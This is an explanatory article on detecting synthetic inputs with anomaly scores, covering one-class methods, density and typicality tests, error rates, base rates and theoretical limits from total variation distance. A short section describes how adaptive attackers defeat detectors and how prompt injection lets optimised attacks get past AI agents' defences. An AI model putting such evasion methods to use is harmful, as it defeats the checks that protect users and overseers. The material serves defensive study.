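# Anomaly detection against synthetic inputs: how it works and when well-crafted samples defeat it

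## Synthetic inputs, anomaly scores and error rates

Anomaly detection means finding observations that do not fit the pattern of normal data. Banks use it to find suspicious card payments, and factories use it to find damaged parts. The detector learns what ordinary cases look like and flags any case that differs from them by more than a set amount. Researchers have since applied the method to synthetic inputs, which a model generates or an adversary crafts and someone then presents as genuine. Examples include generated photographs and survey answers that no person gave.

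Unlike a damaged part, a synthetic input usually comes from someone who wants it to pass the detector. To pass every possible detector, that person would have to reproduce the genuine distribution, meaning the probability distribution from which real, unmanipulated inputs come. It is usually far easier to pass one particular detector, which only requires producing inputs that it accepts. Much of the evidence on these detectors depends on which of these two tasks an adversary faces.

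### Why detectors model the genuine side

An alternative is to train a classifier to distinguish genuine examples from synthetic ones. This works well when the synthetic training examples represent what the classifier will meet later, but often they do not. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (Niu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compiles accuracies for image detectors whose synthetic training examples all came from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One detector, F3Net, scored 99.9% on images from that generator but about 50%, the level of guessing, on images from five others, because it had learned traces specific to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

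Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the general reasons for modelling normal data instead. Anomalies are rare, they seldom come with labels, and they are too diverse for any sample to cover. With synthetic inputs there is a further difficulty, which is that the next generator or attack does not exist yet. Genuine photographs do, in large numbers, and they stay much the same when a new generator comes out. (Not entirely the same: new recording devices and changed writing habits also shift what is normal, and a detector fitted to old data will then flag genuine inputs.)

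Anomaly detection uses how unusual an input is to judge whether it is synthetic, which assumes that synthetic inputs are unusual and genuine ones are not. As a result, a rare genuine input looks suspicious, while a synthetic input that resembles typical genuine ones does not.

Statisticians formally defined "discordant observations" as early as the nineteenth century. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1969 definition that refers to samples that "deviate markedly" from the rest. Machine learning researchers added one-class classification, which fits a detector to examples of only one class. In computer security, James P. Anderson proposed around 1980 that intruders using a borrowed account could be detected by abnormal hours or volumes of use.

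### From input to decision

Ruff and colleagues define an input $x$ as anomalous if the probability density of normal data at that point, $p^{+}(x)$, is no higher than some threshold. Nobody knows this density for photographs or essays, so a detector uses a computable anomaly score instead.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, include about the simplest score of this kind, as a control for more elaborate ones. The input is an image of unknown origin. A general-purpose vision network, DINOv2, turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers in which images with similar content and appearance get similar values. The program then compares this embedding with those of 1,000 photographs known to be real, finds the five nearest, and averages the distances:

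$$s(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\cos(f(x),f(r_i))\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of the image, $r_1,\dots,r_5$ are the five nearest real photographs, and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A large $s(x)$ means the image is far from any real photograph in the reference set.

Zhou and Wang give only a score. A working detector also needs a threshold $\tau$, and flags the image if $s(x)\geq\tau$. One can choose $\tau$ using only genuine data, by scoring another 1,000 real photographs and setting $\tau$ so that only 50 of them reach it. About 5% of genuine images will then trigger a flag. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) instead describes picking the threshold that performs best, for instance in accuracy, on a small validation set of both real and generated images. That can give a better threshold for known generators, but it again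 requires examples of their output.

The acceptance region is the set of all images that score below $\tau$. In this example, it contains every image whose embedding lies near five of the reference photographs, including images that no camera took. The procedure does not check any property that the embedding leaves out, so how well a detector works depends first on the embedding and the scoring rule.

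### Measuring errors

A detector can miss synthetic inputs or flag genuine ones, and these errors need separate measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of synthetic inputs it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a detector that flags everything has a TPR and an FPR of 100%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that genuine inputs tend to get the more suspicious scores. When Zhou and Wang tried the nearest-photograph score above on 800 real images and 700 from seven generators,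 its AUROC was only 0.57, little better than guessing.

AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so a poor detector can still have a high AUROC. Suppose the scores of genuine and synthetic inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.95. A user who tolerates an FPR of 1% then catches only half of the synthetic inputs. Catching 95% of them means accepting an FPR of about 25%. This last figure is called FPR95, the FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class. Papers differ on whether "positive" means synthetic or genuine, and the two conventions can give different numbers for the same detector.

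In the field, the false positive rate (FPR) is easier to measure than the false negative rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran text detectors on web pages crawled from 2019 to 2021, before capable language models, so every flag had to be a false positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did the same with application essays that predate ChatGPT. It could not estimate how many AI-written essays its detectors missed, because there was no record of which later applicants had used AI.

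Both rates also depend on the inputs used to measure them. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combined three open image detectors and got an AUROC of 0.99 on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them generated. On 80 screenshots of mixed origin, the confidence interval for every model tested included 0.5, which is chance level. Eighty images are too few to show how large the drop was, but the result on faces could not be relied on for screenshots.

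### Rare targets and false alarms

TPR and FPR measure how often a detector flags inputs whose origin is already known. Someone reviewing a flagged input doesn't know its origin and needs to estimate how likely it is to be synthetic. That probability also depends on the base rate, the share of synthetic inputs among all inputs the detector receives.

Schnell (2026) works an example through in *Who Wrote This?* Take 10,000 student essays of which 1% are AI-generated, and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Of the 100 AI-generated essays it flags 95. Of the 9,900 human-written ones it flags 495. That makes 590 flags, and only 95 of them, about 16%, are correct. If the FPR falls to 1%, the false flags fall to 99, and 95 correct flags out of 194 come to about 49%. In general, with $\pi$ for the base rate,

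$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

With the TPR fixed at 95%, the formula gives the following shares of correct flags:

| Share of inputs that are synthetic | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

The bottom row is close to most benchmarks, which contain roughly as many synthetic inputs as genuine ones, while the top row is closer to settings where cheating or attacks are unusual. The same arithmetic explains why a message such as "98% AI-generated" need not mean a 98% probability. As Schnell points out, the number may be a rescaled score or an estimated fraction of AI-like sentences, and converting any score into a probability requires an assumption about the base rate.

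Security researchers met this problem long before generated media. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considered a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and the person on duty soon learns to ignore them. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in 100.

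One remedy is to require two detectors to agree. If their false positives are independent, their false positive rates multiply. Two detectors with an FPR of 5% each then have a joint FPR of 0.25%, and at a base rate of 1%, close to four in five joint flags are correct. Some pairs do have independent false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran two text detectors on 1.77 million old English web pages and found that both flagged 5,278 of them, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But independence has to be checked for each pair. In Singh and colleagues' ensemble, the least diverse pair was two versions of one detector with the same architecture.

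### One input or a batch

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually means deciding whether a single input comes from outside a model's training distribution, as the detector has done so far. A distribution-shift detector instead tests whether a batch of inputs as a whole could have come from the genuine distribution. The two problems are the same when the batch contains only one input, as *Failing Loudly* (2018) notes, and *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) calls that the hardest case.

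It is the hardest because weak evidence from many images adds up. If the earlier score with an AUROC of 0.57 follows bell curves of equal width for genuine and synthetic images, the average synthetic image scores about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average genuine one. That gap is next to useless for judging a single image. Averaging the scores of 100 independent images cuts the random variation to a tenth without changing the gap, so the AUROC for telling a batch of 100 synthetic images from a batch of 100 genuine ones is about 0.96.

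The gain depends on how much of the batch is synthetic. If only ten of the 100 images are synthetic, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size and the batch test falls back to 0.57. *CADet* (2022) reports good detection from batches of just 3 to 20 images, but calls the method impractical for real-world use because all the images in a batch must come from the same distribution. A batch test also does not show which inputs to remove, so it is better suited to checking a whole survey sample than to judging a single essay.

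### What adversaries want and what they know

The synthetic inputs here fall into four groups, and their makers have different aims. Someone who passes off generated images or text as authentic wants people to believe a false origin, so the result must also convince a human reader or viewer. Someone who alters an input to fool a classifier, say by changing a photograph's pixels very slightly, wants it to get the wrong label but look the same to people. Someone who poisons training data plants examples in the data that somebody else will use to train a model, in order to change how that model behaves. Fake survey respondents, whether bots or people who paste in a chatbot's answers, mostly want the payment for taking part, though some may want to shift the results.

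These aims matter to the defender because they limit what the adversary can submit. An altered photograph must stay close to the original, while a fake respondent who only wants to be paid can give any answers that pass.

The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts adversaries by their knowledge as well as by their goals. For detectors, three levels are enough:

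- An unaware adversary makes synthetic inputs without knowing that a detector is in place.
- A black-box adversary knows about the detector but sees at most its outputs. Such an adversary can submit variants and keep those that pass, or build a surrogate detector, defeat that, and hope that the same inputs also pass the real one.
- A white-box adversary has the detector's internals, and can compute how each small change to an input would move the score.

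Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use a similar scale, and in one of their experiments the results at its two ends differ widely. They tested a network with an additional output class for altered images on a standard set of handwritten digits. When the attack targeted the original, unprotected network, the detector caught 98.5% of the altered images. When they ran the same attack directly against the protected network, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the images had to be only about 10% larger on average.

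The reason is that a TPR is an average over a particular collection of synthetic inputs. A test on unaware adversaries uses inputs that nobody chose with the detector in mind, whereas an adaptive attacker knows of the detector and designs inputs to pass it. The detector's 98.5% catch rate on the test inputs then matters little. The attacker's success depends on whether the acceptance region contains any input that serves their purpose, and on how much work it takes to find one. Classical anomaly detection could largely ignore this. Ruff and colleagues point out that several standard methods implicitly assume anomalies are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs. That assumption is tolerable when the anomaly is a fault such as a worn bearing, but poor when an attacker is aiming for the region where genuine data lie.

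Later experiments on other systems show similar gaps. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025), a single-step white-box attack cut a generated-image detector's accuracy from 99.8% to 44.7%. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in text that an AI agent will read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the defences that did best against fixed attacks of this kind let up to 50% of attacks succeed once the attacker optimised against them. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats tests with fixed attacks as only a baseline measure of vulnerability.

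A baseline test against adversaries unaware of the detector is still a quick way to rule a detector out, because one that misses their inputs is unlikely to stop better-informed adversaries. Passing a harder test is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the result depends on the tester's skill. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way of setting up a white-box attack often made a defence look much more robust than it was.

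## How anomaly scores are computed and where they go wrong

A detector can score how unusual an input is by its average distance to the five nearest real photographs. Other detectors draw a boundary around genuine data, measure how strongly a classifier responds to the input, or estimate the input's probability density. All of these methods only approximate the genuine distribution, so they can fail even on inputs that nobody designed to fool them.

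### Boundaries and distances

The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) stores some of its genuine training examples and compares each new input with them. It measures similarity with a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that, in the usual choice, is close to 1 for nearly identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The anomaly score is

$$s(x)=\rho-\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho$ so that at most a chosen fraction of the training examples, say 5%, score above zero. If an input is unlike every stored example, the sum is near zero, so the score is close to $\rho$ and the detector flags the input. A closely related method, support vector data description (SVDD), finds the smallest hypersphere that encloses the genuine data in the kernel's feature space and flags anything outside it, as *One-Class Classification for Wafer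 Map using Adversarial Autoencoder with DSVDD Prior* (2021) explains.

Someone has to design the features for such a kernel by hand, and *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) adds that the method scales poorly to large datasets. Deep SVDD therefore replaces the kernel with a neural network $\phi$ that learns its own features. Salehi and colleagues describe the procedure. A preliminary network first learns to compress genuine examples and reconstruct them, and the average of its compressed versions becomes a fixed centre $c$. Training then adjusts the weights $W$ to minimise

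$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l}\lVert W^l\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the embeddings of all $n$ genuine examples towards the centre, and the second keeps the weights of each layer $l$ small. The anomaly score of a new input is the squared distance of its embedding from the centre, $s(x)=\lVert\phi(x;W)-c\rVert^2$.

Nothing in this objective pushes any input away from $c$. A network that maps every input to the centre would make the first term zero and detect nothing. The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) lists precautions against this collapse: the centre must stay fixed during training, and the network should have no bias terms, because a network with them could output $c$ for every input by setting its weights to zero. Even a network that avoids collapse can have a poor boundary. The objective brings genuine embeddings close to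 the centre but does not make them fill the hypersphere evenly, and *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a case with a large empty space inside. An input whose embedding lands in that space passes as genuine, although no genuine example lies near it.

Many detectors skip the special training and measure distance in the embedding $e(x)$ of an existing classifier. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

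$$s(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean embedding of class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much genuine embeddings vary in each direction. A deviation of the same size counts more in directions where genuine embeddings vary little.

### Classifier confidence

A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers for each input, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. A simple detector flags inputs whose highest probability is low. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4, although the classifier responded much more strongly in the first case.

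The energy score keeps this information:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

The energies in the example are about −10 and −5, and the higher one is more suspicious. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real case from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier's top probability was nearly the same for a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

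Liu and colleagues compared the softmax and energy scores on six sets of outside images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images, the softmax score also accepted 51% of outside images on average, and the energy score accepted 33%. They call this error rate FPR95, counting genuine images as positives. The AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets. Part of the remaining error may come from the logits themselves. On ordinary images, some classes get larger logits than others regardless of what the image shows, so *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

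The energy score did far better after Liu and colleagues retrained the classifier to give high energy to a large collection of miscellaneous web images. Only 3% of the outsiders then got through. But *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of such training is equivalent to a classifier that separates genuine images from the training outliers, so the method again depends on having representative examples of what it should reject.

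### Density models and batch tests

A density model learns a function $p_\theta(x)$ by making the average log density of genuine examples as high as possible. Density scoring uses $s(x)=-\log p_\theta(x)$, so improbable inputs get high scores. Normalizing flows, of which a model called Glow is an example, can compute this density exactly. A flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image into a vector of the same length, and training shapes $f$ so that genuine images become vectors with independent, bell-shaped coordinates. The density of the image follows from the density $p_Z$ of those vectors:

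$$\log p_\theta(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $x$.

Judging a whole batch calls for a different kind of score. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities, measured with a kernel like that of the one-class SVM:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

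Here $x$ and $x'$ are random genuine inputs, and $y$ and $y'$ are random inputs from the source of the batch. If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages agree and the result is zero. With a bell-shaped kernel, any difference between the distributions makes the result positive. Estimates from finite samples are rarely exactly zero, even when the distributions match, so the test needs a threshold. To set one, a program pools the genuine sample with the batch, splits the pool at random many times and computes the MMD of each split. It flags the batch if the actual MMD exceeds, say, 95% of these values.

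Given enough data, MMD detects every difference between two distributions, including harmless ones such as a new camera model. With limited data, its sensitivity depends heavily on the kernel's width. A very narrow kernel treats all pairs as dissimilar and a very wide one treats all pairs as similar, so in both cases the three averages barely differ. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that several classical tests for comparing samples can lose power in high dimensions. Comparing embeddings instead of pixels helps, but the test then misses any difference that the embedding leaves out.

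### House numbers that outscore photographs

Density scoring can fail even on cases that look easy, although it seems the most principled of these methods because it estimates the quantity in Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave a higher density to SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, than to CIFAR-10 test photographs. The test photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

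The whole histogram of house numbers was shifted towards higher density, so a few unusual images did not cause this. Stopping the training earlier would not have prevented it. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, gave the same result, and so did other pairs of datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher density to handwritten digits, and one trained on celebrity faces gave higher density to house numbers. The effect runs in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give higher density to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

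A detector that flags low density does worse than chance on this pair. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 0.10. This inversion also occurs without deep learning. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the CIFAR-10 pixels and got an AUROC of 0.02. The inversion rarely emerges in tabular data, as the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) indicates.

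### Typical points and dense points

One explanation is that data rarely fall where the density is highest. In a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density at a point $x$ is $-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ plus a constant, so it is highest at the origin. But the squared distance of a random point from the origin is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1 each, so typical points lie about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$ from the origin, and 95% of points lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from it. The log density at typical points is about 500 nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower than at the origin, which means the density is lower by a factor of roughly $10^{217}$.

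Random points still almost never land near the origin, because probability is density times volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by about $10^{301}$. Moving from radius 31.6 to 15.8 raises the density by a factor of only about $10^{163}$, far too little to make up for the lost volume.

A detector that flags only low density will thus accept the origin, a point that the distribution practically never produces. Nalisnick and colleagues saw something similar with images: of all the inputs they tried on their clothing model, an all-black picture had the highest density, yet the model never generated one. In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusual in either direction. An input passes their typicality test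 if

$$\bigl|-\log p_\theta(x)-H\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over genuine data. They estimate $H$ from the training set and choose $\varepsilon$ by repeatedly resampling genuine examples held out from training. For a batch, the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over all its members replaces the single value.

In the Gaussian example, the condition becomes $\tfrac12\bigl|\lVert x\rVert^2-1000\bigr|\le\varepsilon$, and an $\varepsilon$ of about 44 nats accepts 95% of genuine points. At the origin the left side is 500, so the test flags it. The left side is nearly zero for a point whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other 999 coordinates are zero, so that point passes by a wider margin than most genuine points. Yet a genuine point would essentially never have a coordinate 31.6 standard deviations from the mean. Because the test depends only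 on a vector's length, any nonzero vector will pass if it is rescaled to length 31.6.

Wang and colleagues compared three tests based on the same PixelCNN density models. The likelihood ratio in the last column is the model's density divided by the density implied by a general-purpose image compressor such as PNG, and a low ratio counts as suspicious. The figures are AUROCs for single images.

| Genuine data | Outside data | Low density | Typicality | Likelihood ratio |
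|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

Typicality removes the worst failures but is not reliably good, and on CIFAR-10 against faces it does worse than plain density. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) found a further problem when they tested typicality on a flow's internal vectors. The vectors for CIFAR-10 should have had a length of about 55, but the average lengths for CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces all fell between 42 and 54. A score based on disagreement among several models did much better than checking the length, although their own analysis implied that it should not. These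 benchmarks may also be easier than they look, because Wang and colleagues could often separate the datasets with a simple test of linear correlations between pixels. A good AUROC on them therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has captured what the pictures show.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a different explanation. If the inputs come from some distribution $Q$, their average log density under a model $P_\theta$ is

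$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x)\bigr]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,P_\theta)-H(Q)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises inputs for differing from what the model describes. The second, the entropy $H(Q)$, penalises them for being varied and complex. House numbers incur a larger first penalty than photographs of animals and vehicles, but they are much simpler, so their smaller second penalty can more than make up for it. This could happen even if the model described the photographs perfectly. The second term also suggests why the likelihood ratio does well, since subtracting the log density under a second model cancels $H(Q)$.

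Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue from the formula and did not measure the two terms. They also acknowledge that if no house number could ever occur among the photographs, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, and the first term would be infinite. Real models don't give them zero density, so imperfect fit probably plays a part too.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better models would not remove the problem altogether, because even the exact density of genuine data depends on how the data is represented.

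Their simplest argument needs only one dimension. Let $x$ follow a standard bell curve, and let $F(x)$ be the share of values below $x$. Now describe each value by $z=F(x)$ instead. The change is reversible, so no information is lost. Where a change of coordinates spreads points apart their density falls, and where it pushes them together the density rises, so the new density is the old one divided by the slope of $F$. The slope of $F$ is the old density itself:

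$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{F'(x)}=\frac{p_X(x)}{p_X(x)}=1$$

Under a standard normal distribution, $x=0$ has a density of 0.40 and $x=4$ a density of 0.00013, so 4 looks like an outlier. If we replace each $x$ with its cumulative probability, these values become 0.5 and 0.99997, and both have a density of exactly 1. Density scoring can no longer rank the points, and the typicality test accepts all of them because each has the average log density. A similar construction works in any number of dimensions, and Le Lan and Dinh also show that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking.

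They also describe a set of pixels in which about one in a thousand is white and the rest are close to black. Most people would call the white ones anomalies. But the near-black pixels are spread over a region of colour space a thousand times larger, so the two kinds have equal density, and density scoring flags one shade of dark grey instead.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument shows that when density scoring works, it works partly because of the coordinates. It does not prove that the method fails on any particular kind of data, and they concede that people rarely choose coordinates to sabotage a detector. But for images, the coordinates result from camera settings, compression and resizing that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. The same applies to densities computed on embeddings. Likelihood ratios do not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities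 by the same factor. However, someone must choose the second density, which amounts to guessing how the anomalies are distributed.

### Whether the scores measure the right thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) extends the criticism to detectors built on classifiers. A distance score measures how far an input's embedding is from genuine embeddings, and a confidence score measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. Neither score establishes whether the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the formulas can fix this.

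In one experiment, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then given pictures of dogs. Its training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the embeddings of the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as anomalies with an AUROC of 0.537.

To see how much information larger networks retain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings of both genuine images and outside images, which a real detector would not have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the datasets better. A second source of error, the less useful directions in the embedding, was easier to remove. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions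 raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions required outside examples, and directions chosen for one outside dataset made the detector worse on others.

Confidence scores failed to separate genuine inputs from outside ones because they were low for some genuine inputs and high for some outside ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. These genuine images were hard to tell from outside images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about genuine images. At thresholds that accepted 95% of genuine images, the confidence scores accepted more than 60% of outside images on average across 14 models. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over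 90% of examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets poses the same task, so a user may want its examples accepted.

Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies:

- Adding a distance score to a confidence score helped with some models and datasets but not consistently.
- Training the classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of the familiar classes, which the classifier should have handled.
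- Estimating how uncertain the model is about its own parameters worked less well as genuine training data increased. More data make the parameters more certain, but they do not make outside inputs any rarer.
- An extra "none of the above" class worked only for outsiders similar to its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as those examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice.
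- Larger models trained on more data improved slowly. The oracle's AUROC still fell more than 0.05 short of perfect with the largest one, and the best practical score was well below the oracle.

Newer results mostly support the earlier findings. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 scores on classifiers that included one built on DINOv3-7B, a much newer vision network. Even the best combination accepted 64.4% of outside images at the threshold that accepts 95% of genuine ones. *MOOD* (2026) ran detectors in 264 settings where models predict the properties of materials. Every detector that had no outside examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Classifiers trained with outside examples averaged only 0.54, which suggests that the models' embeddings held little of the relevant information.

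Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues and calls his findings complementary. Part of the apparent failure can come from the benchmark. On a collection of scanned documents, he measured an AUROC of 0.326, then found that the detector had been trained on memos, the class it was supposed to treat as unknown. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He still found the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier with access to labelled outsiders reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without them matched it. The size of the gap varied a lot. Plain distance scores reached a useful 0.85 to 0.94 on the documents, but on one class of newsgroup posts every detector without labels stayed between 0.51 and 0.60.

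*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives conditions consistent with these mixed results. It proves that distance scores fail when genuine and outside inputs differ only in directions along which genuine embeddings hardly vary, and it extends the result to softmax and energy scores. The standard scores should work when outside inputs differ strongly in the features that separate the classes. They are less suited to synthetic inputs, because a generated picture of a cat still shows a cat, and a classifier trained to recognise cats probably responds to it much as it does to a photograph.

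Density models do not determine whether an input comes from outside the genuine distribution either, as Li and colleagues illustrate with a one-dimensional example. Genuine data follow a bell curve centred on 0, outside data follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Density scoring with the correct model flags values far from 0 on either side, giving an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left fits the genuine data badly, but it assigns lower density to larger values throughout the data, and its AUROC is 0.92. In real image embeddings, they also found that detection of outside images steadily improved as they made a density model fit genuine images less well.

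The wrong model performs better because it ranks values in the same order as the ratio of the outside density to the genuine density. No other score can beat that ratio, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, state for classifiers in general. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, therefore treat likelihood ratios as a principled method and not merely a fix for density scoring. But computing the ratio requires a distribution for the synthetic inputs, which changes with every new generator or adversary.

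## What overlap between genuine and synthetic inputs allows a detector to achieve

No score is better than the ratio of an input's probability densities under the genuine and synthetic distributions, but even that ratio leaves errors where the distributions overlap. An input there could have come from either source, and a detector can't tell which from the input alone. The more the distributions overlap, the more often this happens, which limits how well any detector can perform.

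### Total variation distance

Let $P$ be the genuine distribution and $Q$ the distribution of synthetic inputs, with probabilities $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for each possible input $x$. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,|Q(A)-P(A)|=\frac12\sum_x|q(x)-p(x)|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. As an example, take a detector that records only the length of an essay:

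| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| AI-generated | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and half their sum gives a TV of 0.1.

Any detector flags some set of inputs $A$. Its TPR is $Q(A)$ and its FPR is $P(A)$, and by definition these cannot differ by more than TV. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{TV}$$

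For any detector that judges single inputs, the true positive rate (TPR) cannot exceed the false positive rate (FPR) plus the total variation distance (TV) between the genuine and synthetic distributions, whatever the detector's design or training data. If TV is 0.1 and the FPR is 1%, the TPR cannot exceed 11%. Catching 90% of synthetic inputs at the same FPR requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turn this into a bound on the AUROC. Since the TPR cannot exceed 1 either, the ROC curve never rises above $\min(u+\mathrm{TV},1)$, where $u$ is the FPR. The area under that line is

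$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\int_0^1\min(u+\mathrm{TV},1)\,du=\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

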